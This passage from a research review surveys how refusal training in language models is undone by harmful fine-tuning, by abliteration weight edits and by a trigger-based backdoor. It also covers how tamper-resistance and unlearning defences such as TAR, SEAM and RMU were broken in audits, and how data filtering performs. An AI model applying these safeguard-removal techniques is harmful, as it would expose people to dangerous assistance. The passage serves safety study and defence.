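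The predictions mostly held. Yang and colleagues needed 100 examples to undo training on about 100,000. They tested on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories they had left out of the attack data. That data was all in English, but the altered Llama model also violated the rules on 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. A hundred examples on other subjects can't have taught the models all of this, so most of the ability must have been there already. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Llama 2 70B went from 62% to 63% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 81.3%.

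Zhan and colleagues tried 16 harder requests on their fine-tuned GPT-4, and it refused six of them until they had worked on it over several turns of conversation. "Wrapper" is therefore a useful approximation, but refusal does not work like a single switch, since some of it survived the fine-tuning.

### Harmless data also weakens refusal

Customers can weaken refusal by accident when they fine-tune a model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2 7B.

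The cause is unclear. The model may lose what it learned in earlier training, or training it to follow instructions may conflict with training it to decline them. The damage was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. A business that checks its customised chatbot only for hate speech could easily miss the problem.

### Current open-weight models

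More recent models have the same problem. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. It scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. In a smaller test with 64 harmful examples, two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3 70B, reached 0.86 and 0.93, so their size did not protect them.

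The same benchmark includes models from before and after post-training, the stage that contains refusal training, so it gives a rough idea of how much ordinary safety training protects against tampering. The benefit was small and unreliable. Post-training lowered Qwen3-4B's average score under malicious attacks from 0.84 to 0.76, but it raised scores in the Llama 3 family, apparently because the post-trained models wrote better answers once they complied.

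Young tested a different attack, called abliteration, which edits the weights directly and needs no harmful fine-tuning. The study compared an older and a newer release in each of five model pairs, using the same search budget for each and 972 harmful requests. After the established form of the edit, the newer models kept anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal than their predecessors to 37 points more. After a newer form, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one increase, in the OLMo family under the established edit, clearly exceeded the variation between runs. Some recent models may be harder to edit on a fixed budget, but the results show no general trend.

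There is even less published evidence for the largest open models. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested specialised defences against harmful fine-tuning in *A Few Steps Further*, and all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with.

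### Hosted fine-tuning services

A provider can respond to attacks on its service, as OpenAI did in 2023. Its screening initially let through all 100 explicitly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. GPT-4 flagged every one when the researchers used it as a judge, so better screening was clearly possible. After Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results, OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs, though the researchers' training examples still passed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that by December the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning was blocking the harmful datasets in the paper's tests. The filter correctly let harmless datasets through, but fine-tuning on them raised GPT-4's average harmfulness from 1.07 to 4.6 on a five-point scale.

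*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the now usual arrangement, in which the provider runs classifiers over a dataset before training and rejects the dataset if they flag too much of it. This can keep recognisably harmful text out of training, up to the classifiers' error rate. It can't ensure that a model trained on the accepted data will still refuse harmful requests, since even a perfect classifier of harmful text would have passed Alpaca. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that researchers have also deliberately used major companies' moderated fine-tuning services to produce models that comply with harmful requests.

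Testing the finished model is more direct. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found signs that OpenAI does this, since its training logs for GPT-4o-mini included a safety evaluation. But such a test can miss harmful behavior that appears on requests it doesn't include. Qi and colleagues trained a model that gave harmful responses to 4.2% of test requests without a secret trigger and 63.3% of the same requests with it.

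The provider can also mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. This would cost a provider very little, but the share was still well above the original model's 1.8%. With Alpaca as the fine-tuning data, 1,000 safety examples lowered the share only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

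OpenAI is now withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning. It notified developers on May 7, 2026, and *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes the terms. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. The withdrawal will prevent self-serve customers from making new changes to the weights more reliably than any screening could, but it will also prevent legitimate fine-tuning.

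### The case for refusal training

Refusal training is still useful because every copy of the weights includes it. A hobbyist who runs a model on a laptop gets the safeguard without installing extra software, whereas a separate classifier protects only the people who choose to run it.

Refusal training also works well against people who just ask. Llama 2 70B refused 744 of the 783 harmful questions in the test by Lermen and colleagues. GPT-4 answered only four of the 59 in the test by Zhan and colleagues, and those four included tax advice and an article promoting gambling. The protection is weaker against someone who makes a little effort. Under one simple jailbreak that left their weights unchanged, the Llama 2 chat models refused only 35% to 55% of the time.

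Qi and colleagues (2024) distinguish average-case safety (what ordinary users might do by accident) from worst-case security (what any adversary could do on purpose). Refusal training provides a good deal of average-case safety when users don't modify the weights. But with open models, even a casual user can download one of the many copies from which others have already removed refusal.

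## Gradients and defences against harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who can train a model further can remove its refusals, so some researchers have tried to build models that respond badly to such training. A safety guarantee at the gradient layer is a claim that, after any training run in a stated class, the model will either stay below a stated level of harmfulness or fall below a stated level of general ability. The class has to cover everything the attacker can choose, including the data, the training method, the learning rate and the number of steps.

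The part about general ability deals with a hard case, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful answers starts to comply but can no longer do arithmetic or write a coherent paragraph. The attacker has removed its refusals but doesn't have the capable assistant they wanted. Zloczower and colleagues count this as a success for the defence. That seems right as long as the damage appears only after the attack. If the model was already bad at arithmetic when it was released, the safeguard also harms its ordinary users.

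### Gradient masking in image classifiers

*Gradient masking* means that a model has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, even though inputs that would fool it still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine image defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others changed the image at random on every run, so any single gradient was misleading. Others passed the image through a chain of calculations so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control.

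Each problem had a general remedy. An attacker could replace the step that had no slope with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many random versions, or restate the problem to remove the long chain. These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences, leaving the classifiers correct on 0% to 9% of attacked images, and partly defeated the seventh. A classifier trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which doesn't mask gradients, still got 47% right.

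The paper also lists warning signs. An attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. If a test finds otherwise, the search has probably got stuck, and the defence may have only blocked that search.

A failed fine-tuning attack is easily misread in the same way, since it may show only that one search didn't find weights that would make the model comply with harmful requests. Such weights are fairly close to the defended model's, because it usually starts as an ordinary chat model.

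### Representation noising and TAR

Representation noising, the method of Rosati and colleagues, tries to remove the information behind the harmful abilities that refusal training leaves in place. It trains the model to minimise

L = L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

L_harmless is the usual loss on harmless text, and L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. L_noise measures how far each layer's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set the balance between the terms. If those activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the harmful request, and an attacker's training would have little to use.

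The original tests attacked a small Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack, while the defended model's score never rose above 0.13. Extra refusal training did not help. The defence barely affected scores on general benchmarks, and the model could still learn harmless tasks normally.

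Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher learning rates, more data, or harmful questions from a different collection could defeat the defence. The last is a serious limitation because a developer will rarely know what data an attacker will use.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attack inside the training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, starts from a model that already has some safeguard and minimises

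λ₁·E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂·L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated harmful fine-tuning run of up to 64 steps, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, L_retain is low when the model has kept its harmless abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of these two losses. The program attacks the current weights, measures how well the attack worked, and then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack will be less effective.

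This nested form resembles the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but TAR averages over sampled attacks, while their method looks for the worst one. They also restricted the attacker to a small set of changes to the image, whereas someone who holds a model's weights can change them as much as they like.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the researchers tried to raise the attacker's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then stayed low. They had more success training for high entropy, which is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. This eventually thwarted the simulated attack throughout.

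The main test of TAR was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Llama 3 8B originally got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right, but only 28.1% with TAR, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score after fine-tuning averaged 35.2% across 26 different attacks, compared with 61% to 66% for four other methods. TAR also lowered accuracy on other academic subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

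Those are averages, and an attacker can pick whichever of the 26 attacks works best.

### The first audit and a smaller claim

The first version of the TAR paper made the bolder claim that TAR resisted 28 attackers and fine-tuning runs of up to 5,000 steps. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and representation noising on the developers' released models, mostly using the kinds of attack the developers had said these defences could resist.

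Very small changes to the attack could defeat representation noising. The original test presented the attack data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the same attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. When they replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one, the defence made no real difference.

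TAR had a similar problem. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%. A different learning-rate schedule made the attack succeed consistently.

The schedule mattered because the gradients were enormous in the first few steps of an attack on TAR, and the oversized updates probably wrecked the model before it could learn anything. With the new schedule, this didn't happen and the loss fell smoothly. The problem closely resembles the exploding gradients reported in 2018. At least part of TAR's protection came from making a standard search fail at the start, even though the harmful weights could still be reached.

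Qi and colleagues broke the first released TAR model's defence without any training. When they put the test questions into the chat format that Llama 3 expects, the model got more than 45% of the biosecurity questions right, up from about 25%. This refutes the claim that the knowledge had been removed from the weights. The developers traced the fault to biology text accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and they fixed it in a second release. But the second release often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

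Tamirisa and colleagues then found a fault in their tests. A standard software library had ignored their random seeds and used its default, so the test attacks presented data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected the fault, the defence held consistently for 500 steps, but its performance varied widely by 1,000. The final version of the paper, from February 2025, claims resistance for hundreds of steps and tests 26 attackers.

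That revision is a good example of how to measure resistance to harmful fine-tuning. The new claim specifies an attack budget, and the tests average over several seeds. It is also much weaker than the original claim, which was revised because outsiders ran the same attack a few more times.

### SEAM and models that break when retrained

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences fail because harmful data still gives the attacker a useful gradient, however expensive the defence has made it to follow. Their method, SEAM, tries to make the attack ruin the model. Henderson and colleagues had proposed self-destructing models in 2023, and SEAM brings the idea to large language models with the loss

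L = L_unlearn + α·L_refuse + β·cos(g_harm, g_benign)

The cosine compares the directions of the two gradients, one from harmful examples and one from harmless examples. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Training lowers the cosine so that a step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its harmless ones worse. If both gradients have length 2 and the cosine is −0.5, one attack step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.04 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.02.

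The other terms support this trap. L_unlearn raises the harmful loss in advance, which lengthens the attack and gives the damage time to build up. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues found that it also preserved general ability better than training on harmless text.

"Self-Destructive Language Model" claims that its defence, SEAM, puts the attacker in a "no-win situation" in which a weak attack leaves the model harmless and a strong one destroys it. The paper tests SEAM against attackers who hold the weights and can tune their own training, a harder test than many earlier defences faced.

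Calculating exactly how the cosine changes with the weights would take too much computing power, so SEAM uses an approximation. The paper's theorem bounds the error of that approximation and doesn't cover what an attacker can do. The formula compares the two gradients at the weights the developer releases. After a few hundred steps of an attack, both gradients will have changed, and nothing in the formula ensures that they still oppose each other. Installing SEAM takes only 500 training steps, so the undefended model's weights can't be very far from the released ones.

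### Two strategies and four templates

By 2026 there were many such methods. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen and found two basic strategies. *Anchoring* tries to stop further training from making the model harmful. *Self-destruction* lets that training proceed but tries to make the model useless in the process. Behind these strategies they identified four templates for the loss:

| Template | What the developer trains for | Examples | Where protection may end |
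|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safe behaviour after any small change to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Outside the range of changes used in training |
| Information removal | Activations that carry little harmful information | Representation noising | Once further training rebuilds the information |
| Look-ahead | A good outcome after a short simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Under a longer or different attack |
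| Coupling trap | Harmless ability that falls as harmful ability rises | SEAM, SDD | Where the two no longer move together |

Look-ahead, which means simulating an attack during training, can serve either strategy. TAR uses it to train a model that still lacks the dangerous knowledge after an attack, while CTRAP uses it to train a model that breaks under attack.

VAA, from *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), is based on the observation that fine-tuning makes a model forget some safety examples sooner than others. It uses a simulated attack to sort the examples into groups, then trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, focusing more on the group doing worst.

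Anchoring is hard to turn into a guarantee because an attacker can offset a flatter loss by raising the learning rate. In a toy example, a defence has flattened the loss around the released weights, and one weight has to move a distance of 1 before the harmful loss starts to drop sharply. The slope along the way is only 0.001, and each step covers the learning rate times the slope. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves 0.00001 per step and needs 100,000 steps to cover the distance. At a learning rate of 1, it needs 1,000.

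The attacker has crossed the plateau a hundred times faster just by raising the learning rate, although the plateau is exactly as flat as before. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, reduces the number of steps further because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient. In this noiseless example, it would cross in about 100 steps even at the lower learning rate.

Real models are more complicated because they have billions of weights, and a learning rate that suits the plateau may ruin the model once training reaches the steeper region beyond it. Zloczower and colleagues present the plateau as only one possible mechanism, and nobody has shown that it explains every anchoring defence. Where it does apply, flattening only delays attackers, who can choose how long to keep training.

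### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their deliberately simple attack made three passes over the same 9,000 harmful examples in every run, at one of three learning rates. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of the 72 defended runs.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most striking results came from Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs, the increase began during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

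The individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, however, so "all 72" covers some very different outcomes. Here are four of them at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
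| VAA on Zephyr | Never rose above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse, but Zephyr became very harmful and lost only a modest amount of ability. VAA on Qwen3 came closer to the collapse intended by self-destructive defences, even though VAA is an anchoring method. The attacked model complied with some harmful requests but scored roughly at chance on the ability tests.

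VAA on Zephyr is the exception. It kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates and at every point Zloczower and colleagues measured. But even before any attack, the defence had lowered Zephyr's general ability score by more than a third from the undefended model's 0.664. A company is unlikely to release a model that weakened, though the result suggests that strong resistance to this attack is possible with some loss of general ability. They can't say whether the defence would withstand a longer attack.

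The study ran each combination only once and didn't test representation noising, TAR or SEAM. It also tested VAA against purely harmful data, which is harsher than the original evaluation's mix of harmful and harmless examples. But a purely harmful dataset is an obvious thing for an attacker to try on a model with released weights.

### Scoring a defence that damages the model

When a defence works by breaking the model, its measured success depends heavily on the scoring method. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures safety and general ability every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, multiplies the two scores at each point, and combines the products over the whole run. Its safety score is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong.

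TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316 with no added defence, and the top score, 0.358, went to a small Microsoft model that also had none. TAR's average for safety was very high, at 0.917, but its average for general ability was only 0.144.

Both numbers are odd. Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of about 0.75, so 0.917 suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. It had probably stopped functioning, which would raise its safety score because it would get dangerous questions wrong along with all the others.

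Whether this collapse counts against TAR depends on what the defender wanted. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that keeping a model useful after tampering is the attacker's problem, and on that view the collapse is a success. We can't decide from the combined score, because it mixes damage from the attack with damage the defence had already done. Qi and colleagues had found plenty of damage from TAR itself.

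### Attacks that need no training

An attacker may not have to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration, which Young had studied in ordinary chat models. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress the activation pattern associated with refusal, without using gradients.

With ordinary refusal training alone, abliteration raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails questions from 13% to 85%. The rate rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR, so TAR offered quite a lot of protection against this attack and SEAM offered little.

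In these figures, a question counts as answered if any of the attacker's 96 versions of the edit works. With a single version chosen in advance, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM, but only 6% against TAR. Some of TAR's resistance may reflect a weaker model, since the model scored 47.4% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, with TAR, compared with 68.0% without it and 63.0% with SEAM. On two other sets of harmful requests, abliteration succeeded more than 90% of the time against SEAM. The paper gives conflicting figures for TAR on those sets, including both 33% and 77% for the same test, so they are weak evidence.

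None of this refutes SEAM's and TAR's claims, which concerned fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to harmful knowledge that the safeguards leave in the model. Rosati and colleagues found related evidence in 2024. They trained probes to detect harmful content from a model's activations, and the probes did no better after harmful fine-tuning than before, which suggests that the attack used information already in the model.

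*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found the same weakness in three other open models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard. Malicious instructions and changes to the activations both produced substantially more harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test models against tampering with prompts, activations and weights before release.

Kuo and colleagues propose a patch called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. Each training step abliterates a copy of the model, then changes the original weights so that the edited copy would be worse at producing harmful answers. ART follows the same look-ahead template but simulates a different attack.

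ART made abliteration less effective, but the attack still often succeeded. On a small Gemma model with ordinary refusal training, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76% to 55%.

In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining TAR and ART worked best overall, with attack success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for abliteration. With TAR alone, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the earlier experiment on the same model and the same kind of question. The details of how a developer trains the defence evidently matter a great deal, so anyone relying on one of these figures needs to know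 which version it describes.

### When someone else controls the training

A defence that resists harmful fine-tuning for 500 steps could be more useful on a hosted fine-tuning service than in a downloadable model. The provider can set the number of steps, the learning rate and the training program, so the customer can't change most of what the audits varied, but the customer still chooses the data.

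A little evidence suggests that TAR would help there. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR model on economics text, as an honest customer might. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the restricted biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when Qi and colleagues trained a TAR model on ordinary biology text, which TAR's developers had not meant to restrict, the model recovered much of the restricted knowledge. A provider would therefore need to test the defence with harmless data close to the restricted subject.

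## Removing dangerous knowledge or never teaching it

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and tries to stop people from accessing it. A developer could instead try to release a model that lacks the knowledge. This would be a much stronger safeguard, because no prompt or change to the weights can extract a fact that isn't there. An attacker would have to find the dangerous material and teach it to the model.

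### Hidden, deleted or never learned

A model can do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge for three reasons. The weights may still contain the knowledge even though the model doesn't use it, later training may have deleted it, or the model may never have learned it. A developer can't tell from the score alone which reason applies.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of deletion. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Suppose the true answer had been 1949 and the training data had reflected that. An unlearning method has deleted the answer if the weights it produces would be no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols,

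I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after ordinary training, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A model that never saw the date, or anything that implies it, also meets this condition.

A fact is hard to remove when it follows from other facts. If a model forgets who someone's uncle is but still knows their mother and their mother's brother, it can work out the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fully removing one family relationship can require removing more than ten facts. None of the four unlearning methods it tested could remove at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% accuracy on the others. Dangerous biology also overlaps with ordinary biology, so a developer who wants a model to keep its ordinary biology can't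 delete everything that might help someone work out the dangerous parts. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to facts that nobody could realistically guess.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a real model, so Deeb and Roger propose a test. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them, and ask it about the rest. Since the retrained facts give no clue to the others, a large improvement on the others must come from information that was still in the weights.

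They checked the test on invented names and birth years, with questions where guessing would score about 25%. After retraining, a model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones. They also built a model that definitely contained the birth years, by teaching them to the first half of the network's layers and then training only the second half to suppress them. Its accuracy fell to 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%.

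The test can reveal hidden knowledge, but it can't prove that knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also requires unrelated facts, so developers can't use it to check whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### WMDP and RMU

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing real weapons knowledge would have been dangerous, so the questions cover material that leads up to that knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

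A low score suggests that a model doesn't know enough to be much help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because making a weapon takes far more than answering questions. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports the use of WMDP as a proxy.

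The same paper introduced an unlearning method that developed into RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU fine-tunes a model on a *forget set* of text about the dangerous subject and a *retain set* of ordinary text. It minimises

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The new model's activations at one chosen network layer are h, and the original model's are h₀. The direction u is random but fixed, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes this random target. The original version, CUT, used a direction meant to represent a novice's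 ignorance of the subject.

CUT lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. In a smaller model, the method also removed a lot of introductory virology and computer security knowledge that the developers had wanted to keep.

Li and colleagues also found signs that the knowledge was gone. Probes trained on the activations did little better than guessing. In a test on only two questions, a standard gradient attack on the prompt got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500.

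The formula requires scrambled activations at one layer, and Li and colleagues changed the weights of only that layer and the two before it. A model can satisfy the formula by recognising dangerous text and scrambling its activations, without losing anything it had learned, so the knowledge may still have been there.

### The recovery results of 2024 and 2025

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared RMU with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. They also tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers. All three versions started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. These are their scores after each class of attack:

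| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Editing the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

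RMU did worse than refusal training under every attack in the table. Ten examples from the retain set can't have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so it must still have had that knowledge. NPO resisted the attacks better, but it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

RMU did outperform refusal training in one test, which tried to read answers directly from the activations. The best attempt recovered 31.8% of the answers with RMU and 48.2% with refusal training. This helps explain why the original probes were misleading. They read activations, which RMU scrambles, so they could fail even though the weights still held the knowledge.

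The original prompt attack was misleading for a similar reason. The noise RMU adds interferes with a standard gradient search, much like the masked gradients in the image defences of 2018. Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to RMU, tuned it on six questions, and found a prefix that worked across the benchmark. Their best prefixes did not always restore normal conversation, though, so an attacker who recovers the test score may still not have a useful assistant.

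Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used dates of historical events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained each unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model retrained the same way. In one experiment, they applied RMU so strongly that general accuracy fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered the forgotten dates.

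The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Knowledge from brief fine-tuning seems easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so a method that has succeeded only on invented facts may fail on real ones.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on a larger scale. They attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B in 11 ways, five through the prompt and six by changing the activations or weights. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For every method that had kept the model useful, attacks restored more than 30 percentage points of WMDP accuracy. For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored more than 25 points. TAR, the defence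 trained against simulated fine-tuning, was the exception, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

A company that keeps its weights private can also fine-tune its own model to get a cautious, though imperfect, estimate of what a future jailbreak could extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 models, it recovered at least as much as a private prompt attack used by the UK AI Security Institute.

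### Deep Ignorance

If training can't reliably delete knowledge, a developer can keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in August 2025 by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

The filter has two stages. The first is a keyword blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subjects in WMDP. Any document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier that selects which of the remaining documents to remove. It keeps a paper that mentions pathogens for an ordinary reason, for example. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

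Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional text. The *strong filter* used the blocklist alone in both phases, and removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The *weak filter* also used the blocklist alone in the main phase, but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%. All the models trained on the same total number of tokens, so the filtered ones saw some of the permitted text more than once.

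O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models knew much less about the restricted subjects, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To check that the models lacked knowledge and weren't just bad at multiple-choice tests, the researchers also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format.

They then fine-tuned the models on the documents used to build the blocklist. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout the attack, which ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards that developers had added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models had originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues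 themselves say that it is not a large amount.

A second test fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on biological threats. That is strong evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the material. The 10,000-step attack instead measures how hard it is to teach them the material.

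All of these models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how a much more capable model would behave.

### Where filtering fails

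A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. This matters because many systems now let a model search the web and read the results.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model. That is a good answer for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a long technical paper that the attacker can't understand, since a capable model could explain it or combine it with other papers. Filtering limits the knowledge a model gets from training, so a developer who also wants to limit the model's help with documents users supply needs another safeguard.

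The other weakness appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered model's activations. They searched for changes that would make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then tried the same changes on new questions. The attack was surprisingly effective in the multiple-choice format but failed when the prompt left out the alternative answers. They suspect the attack led the model to use tricks for multiple-choice tests. The difference between formats fits this explanation, but they did not confirm it.

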